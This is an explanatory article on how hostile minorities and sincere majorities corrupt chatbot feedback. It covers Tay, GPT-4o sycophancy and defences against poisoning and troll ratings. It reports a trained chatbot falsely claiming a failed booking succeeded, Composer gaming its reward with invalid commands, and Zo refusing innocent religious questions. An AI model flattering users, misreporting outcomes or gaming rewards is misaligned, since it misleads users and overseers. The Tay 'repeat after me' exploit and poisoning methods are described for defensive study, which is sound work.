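# Adversarial Minorities and Sincere Majorities as Sources of Corrupted Chatbot Feedback

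## How do chatbots learn from their users?

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversation. Within hours, hostile Twitter users had pushed it into posting racist and sexist messages. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Its training had counted thumbs-up from satisfied users as a reward.

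User feedback, meaning any signal from users that a developer uses to change a chatbot, played a part in both failures. It includes the messages users type, their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the answer they pick when shown two, and whether they come back. A modern chatbot is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers usually pay people to judge the model's answers for this further training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that feedback from ordinary users is also attractive because it is free, tracks the satisfaction and usage that developers earn money from, and could help the chatbot adapt to each person.

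### The routes from user to model

The simplest way for a chatbot to learn from its users is to copy them. Cleverbot, a web chatbot that went online in 2008, searches past conversations for something close to what the user has typed and replies with what a human once said in response. It can pass one user's words on to another without anyone rating them.

Developers of current chatbots also train them on conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves in this way unless a user opts out. But training on users' messages doesn't necessarily teach a chatbot to imitate them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta used real users' messages as prompts, had a model write several answers to each, scored the answers automatically, and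 kept the best one for training if its score passed a threshold.

A thumbs up or down is an explicit rating, which a user gives deliberately to express an opinion of a particular answer. Pressing the button often sends the developer more than the rating. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's account before using it. Few people press the button, though. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations included a rating. If other chatbots get similar rates, the people who rate answers are a small, self-selected share of users, and a few keen raters can influence the feedback well out of proportion to their number.

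A choice between two answers is also an explicit rating. A thumbs-up may reflect an easy question or a good mood, but these affect a comparison less because both answers share the same prompt and the user's mood. However, a comparison requires producing a second answer and interrupting the user with it. Williams and colleagues note that developers generally get their free feedback as thumbs and their paired comparisons from paid raters. Users sometimes provide comparisons too. OpenAI, for example, measures side-by-side choices, among other things, when it tries a new model on ChatGPT's users.

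Usage measures are a by-product of people using a chatbot, and developers can interpret them as feedback even though users don't intend them that way. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Meta's team recorded whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Messages can also provide unintended feedback, when a user's next line shows that the last answer missed the point.

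Almost everybody leaves by-products. In the Cider Chat study, the researchers could look for satisfaction or annoyance in the follow-up messages of about 67% of conversations, while only 2% had thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. By-products may also be less distorted by politeness. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on a small model that learns from its users while in use, points out that a user who has politely given up does not buy. The same paper warns that behaviour is also a biased signal, and that some of it arrives late, as when a customer returns an item days after the conversation.

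How much a model can learn from such traces is less clear. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of chat logs for follow-up messages that contained feedback, and trained models on what those messages said. The training helped on short test questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to skip the thumbs button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to press it once they had a concrete answer, so a model that predicted thumbs came to favour wordy answers over questions. Users also pressed it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good-nights, which tied the signal to flattery. Meta's team ended up using predicted thumbs and predicted continuation only to help rank candidate answers, and kept both out of the stage of training that optimizes a score most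 strongly.

### Live learning and batch training

How user input is handled before it changes a chatbot matters more than the route by which it arrives. In live learning, a system changes its behaviour as user input comes in, without any review. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the chatbot Tay as learning this way and groups it with Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, both of which kept updating on whatever samples they received. In all three cases, the attackers made their misleading samples after the system was public and relied on it to keep learning.

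In batch training, the developer collects user data over a period, screens it, trains a new version, and tests that version before release. This is now the usual arrangement. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes model providers as updating periodically on feedback from ordinary users, and reports a widespread assumption that the large number of users dilutes any one person's bad votes. Meta deployed eight versions of its social chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. Before each round of training, the team filtered the conversations for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicates, and limited each AI character to 3% of the sample.

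The gap between collecting feedback and releasing an updated model can be short. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, call the method "real-time", but it is still batch training with very small batches, because each cycle gathers a large quantity of interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests it before release. Those tests distinguish Composer from Tay, but a five-hour cycle leaves time for automatic tests and not for a week-long trial of every version.

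Developers have a reason to shorten the wait between collecting feedback and training on it. Feedback is most useful when it concerns the model now in training, because it then bears on mistakes that this model actually makes. Meta's team compared a model trained on recent user prompts with one trained on prompts from earlier versions' traffic, and the recent prompts raised engagement per active user by 10.6% relative to the older ones. The delay gives a developer time to inspect the data, but it also makes the data worse. A company in a hurry will feel that drawback every day and see the benefit only when something has gone wrong.

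### From pretrained model to release

OpenAI described its own process in general terms in May 2025, when it explained the GPT-4o episode. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT a year earlier. Each update combined many smaller changes, which staff had often tested separately first.

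An update starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or by existing models.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, where most user ratings enter training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer gets a score, called a reward signal. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, and the weights matter as much as the choice of signals, because adding a new signal dilutes the old ones unless the developer rebalances them. OpenAI thinks this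 dilution happened when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in April 2025.

Training a chatbot involves too many answers for people to score them all. Developers therefore use human ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot using those predictions as a reward signal, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model only estimates human preferences, and its estimates can be rough for loosely defined qualities. For example, Meta's reward models predicted which of two replies was more engaging. They matched the annotators' choice a little over 70% of the time on pairs where three annotators had all agreed, but matched the label of one randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time.

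A chatbot learns to do whatever earns reward, including things nobody meant to reward. This can happen even when no user gives dishonest or odd ratings, as it did with Cursor's model Composer. Cursor's developers used to throw away training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer was therefore never penalized for invalid commands, and it learned to issue one on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

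Developers then test the finished candidate model. According to OpenAI, its tests began with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Staff with experience in model design also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automatic tests miss. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and no such evaluation covered flattery of well-meaning users.

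The last step before general release is an A/B test, in which the developer gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they rate and use them. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. Meta typically sent 10% of its traffic to the new version and 10% to the old for a week, and measured how often people engaged with the chatbot and how much active users engaged. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch beat the baseline. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use among a small number of users.

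Users help set the rewards and then help judge the resulting model, often through the same buttons. An A/B test can show that people dislike a new model, but it is much less suited to showing that they like it for a bad reason.

### Hostile raters and honest ones

Data poisoning means deliberately putting misleading examples or ratings in the data a model learns from. NIST's definition requires that the attacker control part of the training data, and anyone who can rate a chatbot's responses controls a very small part of it. Sycophancy, which does not require an attacker, is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for a different response. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

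We can distinguish the two sources of corrupted feedback by asking whether the rater intends to mislead and whether the rater differs from the other raters. The terms "poisoning" and "sycophancy" distinguish them less well, because poisoning is something people do to a model and sycophancy is a way a model behaves.

An adversarial minority is a small group of users who deliberately give misleading input or ratings to change the chatbot, so their feedback differs from what most people tell it. A sincere majority consists of ordinary users who rate honestly but share a tendency, such as liking agreement, that differs from what the developer wants rewarded, though they may never have noticed the difference.

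Users can share tendencies other than a weakness for praise that make their feedback misleading. Williams and colleagues list several reasons why user feedback can mislead, and only one of them, deliberately steering a chatbot toward harm, involves bad intent. People like answers that confirm their views. They also rate answers before seeing the consequences, and they rate actions they cannot see. In one of the paper's simulations, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the failure, and neither could a real customer, however honest or clever. The simulated user tended to give bad ratings to a chatbot that admitted the failure. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through.

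Whether raters are sincere is a separate question from whether they are in the minority. Some people rate honestly but are still unusual, for instance because they depend on a chatbot far more than most users do. Because so few people rate answers, an organised group that is tiny among all users might be a majority of those who rate answers on some obscure subject. The developer can measure how far a vote departs from the rest, but it has to guess the motive, because a thumbs-up from a prankster looks the same in the records as one from a grateful customer.

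## What went wrong with Tay?

Many of Tay's attackers discussed the attack on a public message board, so their motives were clear. They certainly got the chatbot to post vile things, but it is much less certain whether they also taught it anything. This uncertainty matters because Tay is the usual example of a chatbot that learned bad lessons from its users.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American girl and was meant for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft had built it from anonymised public data and material by improvisational comedians. The company called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding" and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

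News reports described two ways Tay might learn from its users. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations with users to tailor its speech to each of them. A bot that learns only this way can pick up bad habits from a troll, but only that troll will see them. CNNMoney described a riskier design, in which a single central program behind all three services picked up new language as people talked to it.

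Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the attack on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum where trolling is common, began at 11:00. For almost six hours, people there sent the bot abuse more or less at random and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that if someone told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they typed next. Five minutes later, another user posted instructions on 4chan.

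By the evening Tay had posted tweets praising Hitler, wishing death on feminists and blaming George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks. Just after midnight it signed off with a message about needing sleep. Microsoft suspended the account about 16 hours after launch and deleted many of the worst posts. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, an average of about 100 a minute, too many for staff to read as they went out.

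Microsoft's first explanations were slightly inconsistent. In a statement included in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company described Tay as a machine learning project and said that some of its responses "as it learns" were inappropriate and reflected how certain people were talking to it. But according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016), a spokesperson told the publication that users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The first statement implies that Tay learned from the abuse, while the second is equally consistent with people simply misusing a feature.

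On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which it took full responsibility. He did not explain what the vulnerability was.

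### Dictated or learned?

Tay could have produced an offensive tweet in several ways. A user could have dictated it, or coaxed the bot into agreeing with something hateful in the same conversation. Tay could have picked up the words from one user and later repeated them to another. Or it could have composed the tweet from the public data Microsoft started with, without any help from trolls. A dictated tweet counts as data poisoning only if the words stayed in the system and affected later replies.

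The evidence for dictation is strong. In *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on his security blog flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer argued that nobody had taught Tay anything. He wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. The attackers would then screenshot only Tay's last message, so that the bot seemed to have come up with it. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so others cannot check his count. But The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies made on request.

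Thomas's timeline supports this. Nearly six hours of random abuse amused the trolls, but in his view it didn't corrupt the bot, and the real trouble began when somebody found the command. If Tay had been learning quickly from hostile conversation, the effects should have been obvious by mid-afternoon. Thomas at first believed that dictated text entered Tay's language system and came back in later conversations, but he withdrew this claim after looking for an example and finding none. However, he had no access to Tay's code and relied on the tweets he could find.

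The best-known evidence that Tay learned from users is a reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked Tay whether Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives the reply as an example of Tay internalising the trolls' language and repeating it without being told to.

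That is possible, but the reply shows only that Tay could be offensive without a user dictating its words, not where those words came from. TheWrap's *Microsoft’s ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Twitter Bot Tay Turns Nazi, Is Shut Down* pointed out that the idea that Hitler invented atheism was an old internet joke. A troll could have typed it to Tay that afternoon, or it could already have been in the public data. Thomas thought the sentence looked like ordinary output from language software that had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then attached them to the wrong person. Establishing poisoning would require tracing the phrase to an attacker's earlier message and preferably also showing that Tay had answered such questions differently before. Neither The Verge nor IEEE Spectrum provides such evidence.

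Other replies that users didn't dictate have the same problem. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses one in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that it was made up. Tay called Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another. It called feminism a cancer and also posted that it loved feminism. If the trolls had thoroughly retrained the bot, we might expect more consistent hostility. The mixture is closer to what Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). He thought Tay recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words, and doubted that this deserved to be called learning. Some of those strings may still have come from the trolls.

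Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university case study, comes closer to showing that Tay learned a claim from a user. A troll tweeted to Tay that Jews had "prolly" carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted the same claim without the "prolly". This suggests Tay learned the claim, but the account leaves open whether Tay was replying to the same troll. If so, Tay was repeating the claim within one conversation, not taking it into conversations with other people.

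Some critics tried to settle the matter by working out what sort of program Tay was. In a second post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that "repeat after me" was a hand-written rule left over from ALICE, a much older free chatbot. He had found such a rule in a set written for ALICE. When he tried the phrase on the standard version of ALICE, it answered with three dots, but a similar command, "repeat this", worked. Rules of this kind therefore existed, but that is weak evidence that Tay used them.

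An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research, insisted that it was a search engine and not AI. Even if so, Tay could still have been poisoned, because any search system that draws on its users' past messages, as Cleverbot does, will sooner or later return the hostile ones. The commenter compared Tay's tweets to the offensive results that Google returns after a "googlebomb", a kind of poisoning in which people plant misleading links to change what the search engine finds.

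An outsider would have trouble resolving this now because Microsoft deleted virtually all of the offensive tweets. Gizmodo noted at the time that the remaining copies were screenshots, some of which might be fake. Judging from the surviving evidence, users dictated many of the offensive tweets, but Tay also posted a smaller number of offensive replies that nobody dictated and whose origin is unknown.

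Writers on security have generally been more confident. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, cites Tay to show that poisoning is more than an academic exercise, and a memorandum from the Israeli institute INSS (2026) lists it first among prominent real-world cases. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, combines the two explanations. According to its entry, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) likewise states that Tay would both repeat a phrase and add it to its vocabulary. That may be right, but Thomas dropped this claim for lack of an example.

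Tay is therefore good evidence that a small, organised group can wreck a public chatbot in a day, but rather weak evidence that it can do so by corrupting what the chatbot learns. This matters when choosing a remedy, because screening the data a chatbot learns from does not stop it from repeating text that users dictate to it.

The cause is clearer in the case of a hobbyist's chatbot. Thomas quotes its developer, who said the bot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He traced the change through the logs to one vitriolic user. He left the bot running to see if it would recover, and after a few months of other conversation it was much less racist, though it still lapsed now and then. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but live learning can clearly go wrong in the way people think it did with Tay, whether or not that is what happened to Tay.

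### The comparison with XiaoIce

Microsoft had some reason to expect a better outcome. It had released another chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and according to Lee, 40 million people were using it by March 2016. CNNMoney reported that XiaoIce worked similarly to Tay and had run "without issue".

One explanation is that Tay and XiaoIce had different users. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that some of the press called XiaoIce "nicer" or "kinder". Those labels imply that each bot simply absorbed its country's manners, which ignores the deliberate effort to pollute Tay. Many of XiaoIce's users turned to it when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and people who confide in a chatbot have little reason to sabotage it. But XiaoIce also talked to people through Weibo, a Chinese social network, so it wasn't entirely sheltered from an audience.

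Another explanation is that Tay was badly designed. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, argued that Microsoft should have planned for the abuse any bot on Twitter would meet. But sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*), and it gave safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects. Microsoft had also cleaned and filtered the public data Tay started with, but CNNMoney observed that the same filtering didn't seem to cover what Tay picked up after launch. Hammond listed fixes that people were already suggesting, such as a list of banned terms, a human moderator, or a rule against using newly learned material in public. He considered these sensible but superficial, because Tay most needed the ability to recognise when someone was messing with it.

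If XiaoIce had no command like "repeat after me", or if Microsoft removed one at some point in its first two years, then we don't need a difference in national manners to explain why it fared better than Tay. We can't tell from Lee's apology whether either was the case. XiaoIce's record does suggest that a chatbot can talk to millions of people for a long time without collapsing as Tay did, but it doesn't show whether the reason was kinder users or better rules.

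### Withdrawal and replacement

Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop, posting several times a second that someone was too fast and should take a rest. Each of these tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so they filled the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the bot down again, made the account private, and never released Tay to the public again.

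In December 2016 Microsoft launched a successor, Zo, first on Kik. Zo avoided contentious topics, including politics and religion. If a user kept pressing, it left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye", as IEEE Spectrum reported. This left trolls fewer topics to exploit, but it also shut out anyone with an innocent question about religion. The restrictions did not always work, and Zo once told a reporter that the Quran was violent. Zo remained active until 2019. Microsoft had contained the original failure by withdrawing Tay, and had then offered a more restricted bot. It never showed the public a repaired Tay that could talk as freely as the original and withstand the same attack.

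### Why everyone noticed

Tay's failure was easy to see because it happened in public. The bot gained over 50,000 Twitter followers within a day, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), and anyone could read and share its tweets. The trolls shared them too, because they wanted to provoke outrage.

Judging the content also took no expertise. People can disagree about whether a chatbot has been too encouraging, but hardly anyone would dispute that it shouldn't praise Hitler. The change was also abrupt enough to see without statistics. One Twitter user put an early tweet, in which Tay called humans "super cool", beside the later ones and remarked that it had gone "full nazi" in under 24 hours.

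All this made it obvious that something had gone wrong, but not what. People also noticed so quickly because the attackers wanted an audience. A group that wanted a chatbot to recommend a certain product, or to get one fact wrong, would have good reason to keep quiet, and we can infer very little from Tay about how long such a group might go unnoticed.

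## How do delay and filtering stop hostile users?

Once a 4chan user had posted instructions for "repeat after me", anyone reading the thread could try the trick on Tay and see the result within seconds. A developer can make such attacks less rewarding by waiting before user input changes the chatbot, limiting how much one person contributes, and discarding contributions that look hostile. These measures would not have stopped Tay from posting dictated text. That would have required checking the bot's output.

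### Waiting before training

Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022 and intended to keep improving it through conversations with the public. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite Tay as an example of what hostile users can do to such a project. They describe their chatbot as learning "continually", but explain in a footnote to the title that Meta would train it in successive large batches rather than update it online.

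With batch training, someone who submits a thousand bad ratings has to wait for the next release to find out whether they had any effect, and that release will probably include many other changes that obscure it. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on his anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) similarly advises developers to reveal as little as possible, as late as possible, to people who test malicious files against a detector, because attackers improve their methods by trial and error.

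Waiting also gives the developer time to inspect the feedback. Staff can search a whole batch at once, and some attacks are visible only when many ratings are viewed together. One thumbs-up on a bad answer means little, but 500 from accounts created on the same afternoon would be worth investigating.

If the new version still turns out badly, the developer can restore the old one and discard the batch of feedback. A chatbot that changes with every message has no obvious earlier version to restore unless the developer has saved copies.

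The delay is useful only if the developer uses it to check the new model. Bursztein recommends comparing each newly trained model with its predecessor. Developers can do this with a "dark launch", in which both models process the same live traffic but users see only the old model's results. Developers can also run the new model on past data, or try it on a fraction of users. A large unexplained difference suggests that something in the new data has shifted the model.

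Such a comparison can't show whether the shift is good. To check that, Bursztein suggests a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a model must classify correctly before launch. Attackers can't corrupt this set through the feedback buttons, because staff choose what goes into it. But it detects damage only in the kinds of cases staff thought to include.

### Limiting each person's share

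A patient attacker can wait for the next batch. Unlike Tay's attackers, spammers want their mail delivered and don't need an audience. Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammers regularly marked huge quantities of spam as "not spam" in Gmail, hoping to shift the boundary the filter had learned between junk and real mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein doesn't say how far any of them moved the filter.

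His main remedy is to keep a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples it accepts from each user. It can also give each additional report less weight, so that a user's hundredth report counts for much less than the first.

OpenAI used a cap of this kind for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a limit of 200 prompts per user ID. The final stage of training used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, so a single user ID could have supplied at most about 0.6% of them. OpenAI also split the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise a model could have scored well on the test by learning one heavy user's habits.

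OpenAI adopted the cap to get a variety of uses. It is a limited precedent for handling user feedback because the users supplied only the questions. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, wrote the example answers and ranked the model's attempts. A hostile user could have slightly shifted the range of subjects but could not have ranked a bad answer highly.

Removing duplicates deals with people who repeatedly send the same thing. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT by looking for prompts that shared a long opening passage. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, removes duplicates before it calculates its rankings. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that 2.1% of the site's data was some variation of "hi", and that other duplicates came from single users who repeated a prompt several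 times in a row. Most of these people were presumably bored or testing the site, but removing duplicates would also weaken a crude attack. A more careful attacker would reword each message, which takes almost no effort with a language model.

A bigger weakness of caps is that they count accounts, not people. Bursztein calls the widespread use of such limits a major reason for the busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses. A cap therefore makes an attack more expensive, which will deter casual vandals sooner than a spammer with a budget. Caps do even less against a crowd, because nobody exceeds a limit if each person leaves one rating. In 2017, for example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. For cases like this, Bursztein advises developers never to let feedback trigger a penalty directly, but to first assess whether it is authentic and then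 combine it with other evidence.

### Filtering what people write

Content filters check the text itself. BlenderBot 3 had a list of suspect keywords and a safety classifier, a model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. Meta applied both to the user's messages and the bot's replies. If either check flagged a message, the bot changed the subject.

Meta had good reason to screen what people wrote. It asked paid online crowdworkers to judge a sample of the conversations, and they rated 31% of the human turns as poor. They considered 42% of those poor turns rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all human turns in the sample. Most of the other poor turns were off topic or made no sense.

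Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on data from the public website. In trials with a smaller version, they added all the users' messages, unsorted, to the text the bot learned to imitate. The share of its replies that a reward model scored as good fell from about 83% to 79%. The bot's own past messages were better conversation on average, and adding those instead raised the share slightly, to 84%.

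The amount of hostility also depended on publicity. Before the official launch, Meta attracted a few users with a small advertising campaign, and their conversations were much less adversarial. After news reports and social media posts about the bot, more people came to provoke it or to argue about politics and Meta's chief executive. Filters that a developer sets during a quiet trial may therefore be too lax once the bot is widely publicized.

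Content filters are of little use against dishonest ratings, because a thumbs-up contains no words. Xu and colleagues tested whether people who write abuse also rate dishonestly, which would be a reason to discard their ratings too. They separated out the conversations in which the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of messages, about a quarter of the total. In these hostile conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 77% of the replies that users hadn't rated. In ordinary conversations the figures were 92% and 85%. Likes from hostile conversations were thus less informative but still useful, and the researchers concluded that much of this feedback was genuine. When they trained the full-size chatbot, they nevertheless took the cautious step of discarding examples marked as good if the user had written anything unsafe, which probably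 removed some honest feedback.

### Judging users by their record

Meta's researchers also noticed that a BlenderBot 3 user who wrote one unsafe message was more likely than others to write another. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether a developer could use this tendency to clean its data. They built SafetyMix, a benchmark in which a safety classifier must learn from a mix of honest users ("helpers") and trolls.

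The researchers started with messages that crowdworkers had written and correctly labelled as safe or unsafe. They divided 200 of these among simulated users, about ten messages each. In the main experiment, half the users were trolls, who flipped 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all the labels were wrong. They then trained a classifier on the users' labelled messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

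To find suspicious labels, they divided the training data into several parts and trained a model on all but one of them. They then compared this model's predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part, and repeated the process until they had checked every label. They tried several ways of using the disagreements:

- Example-level removal discards each label that the model disagrees with.
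- User-level removal discards everything from a user whose labels disagree with the model too often.
- Combined removal discards the worst users entirely and then removes individual suspicious labels from everyone else.

They also measured perfect removal, which is possible only in a simulation because it requires knowing which labels are false. The table gives the classifier's error rate with each kind of troll. "Disguised" text is text written to be hard to classify, such as an insult without rude words.

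| Users mixed with helpers | Ordinary training | Example-level removal | User-level removal | Combined removal | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard trolls: flip 80% of labels on ordinary text | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls: flip 80% of labels on disguised text | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe trolls: mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
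| Unsafe trolls: mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls: label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls: write only disguised unsafe text and mark it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, example-level removal cut the error from 31% to 19%, and combined removal cut it to 12%. Looking at users helps because trolls offend repeatedly. A checking model that is right 80% of the time will disagree with about two in ten of an honest user's labels, and with about seven in ten of the labels from a troll who flips 80% of them. One disagreement could easily be the model's mistake, but seven out of ten are hard to explain that way. Combined removal found 83% of the trolls' bad examples, compared with 68% for example-level removal.

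Removing whole users without checking individual labels did worse than example-level removal, with an error of 23%. It threw out good data, since even these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, and a developer with only 200 examples can't spare much. The shortage of data also explains why perfect removal left an error of 8% rather than 4%. Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method that scored each example partly on its own and partly on the average of the user's other examples. Its error was 15%, and unlike the methods in the table, it did no harm when everyone was honest.

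None of these methods beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls. Ordinary training gave an error of 21%, and the best alternative, which blended users' labels with the classifier's own predictions during training, only equalled it. Every method that removed or flipped labels did worse.

Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the trouble may be that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised unsafe text, since the helpers wrote only ordinary messages. A model that has only seen such text marked "safe" has little basis for classifying it as unsafe. Example-level removal found just 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and about 70% of what it discarded came from helpers. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because user-level removal discarded 63% of the trolls' data and none of the helpers', yet produced the highest error in the table.

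The researchers also tried the approach on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users, which crowdworkers had labelled good or poor. An existing safety classifier found the poor messages more accurately when its score for each message took the same user's other messages into account. Repeat offending therefore occurs among real users as well as in the simulation, where the researchers had built it in.

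Ju and colleagues trained a small safety classifier, not a chatbot, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how often a chatbot would misbehave after learning from trolls. A real service would normally have far more data and a smaller proportion of trolls, which should make filtering easier. But real attackers can study the filter, while the simulated ones followed a fixed script.

Xu and colleagues later used the user-level method on about 94,000 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the gain was modest. A reward model trained on all the ratings was right about 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings reached 88.8%. This comparison somewhat favours the crowdworker ratings, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test.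 Still, using fewer but more careful paid ratings improved the reward model much more than filtering the free ones.

### Trust scores

A developer can also keep a running score for each user. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical test for voters who behave oddly. The site uses votes to rank models rather than train them, but hostile voters pose much the same problem.

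The test measures how surprising each vote is, given how earlier visitors voted on the same pair of models. Suppose 99 people have compared two models and only 10 of them preferred the second. If a newcomer also votes for the second model, the vote gets a value p = (10 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.11. A lower value means a more surprising vote. The test then adds up −2 ln p over all of the newcomer's votes and compares the total with a threshold, set at the most that chance would plausibly produce. On the stricter of the two settings the researchers tried, one such vote scores 4.4, which is below the threshold of 7.8. Ten in a row score 44, which is above the ten-vote threshold of 35. The site runs the comparison at five randomly chosen points in a user's first 100 votes, so that a hostile voter can't plan around it.

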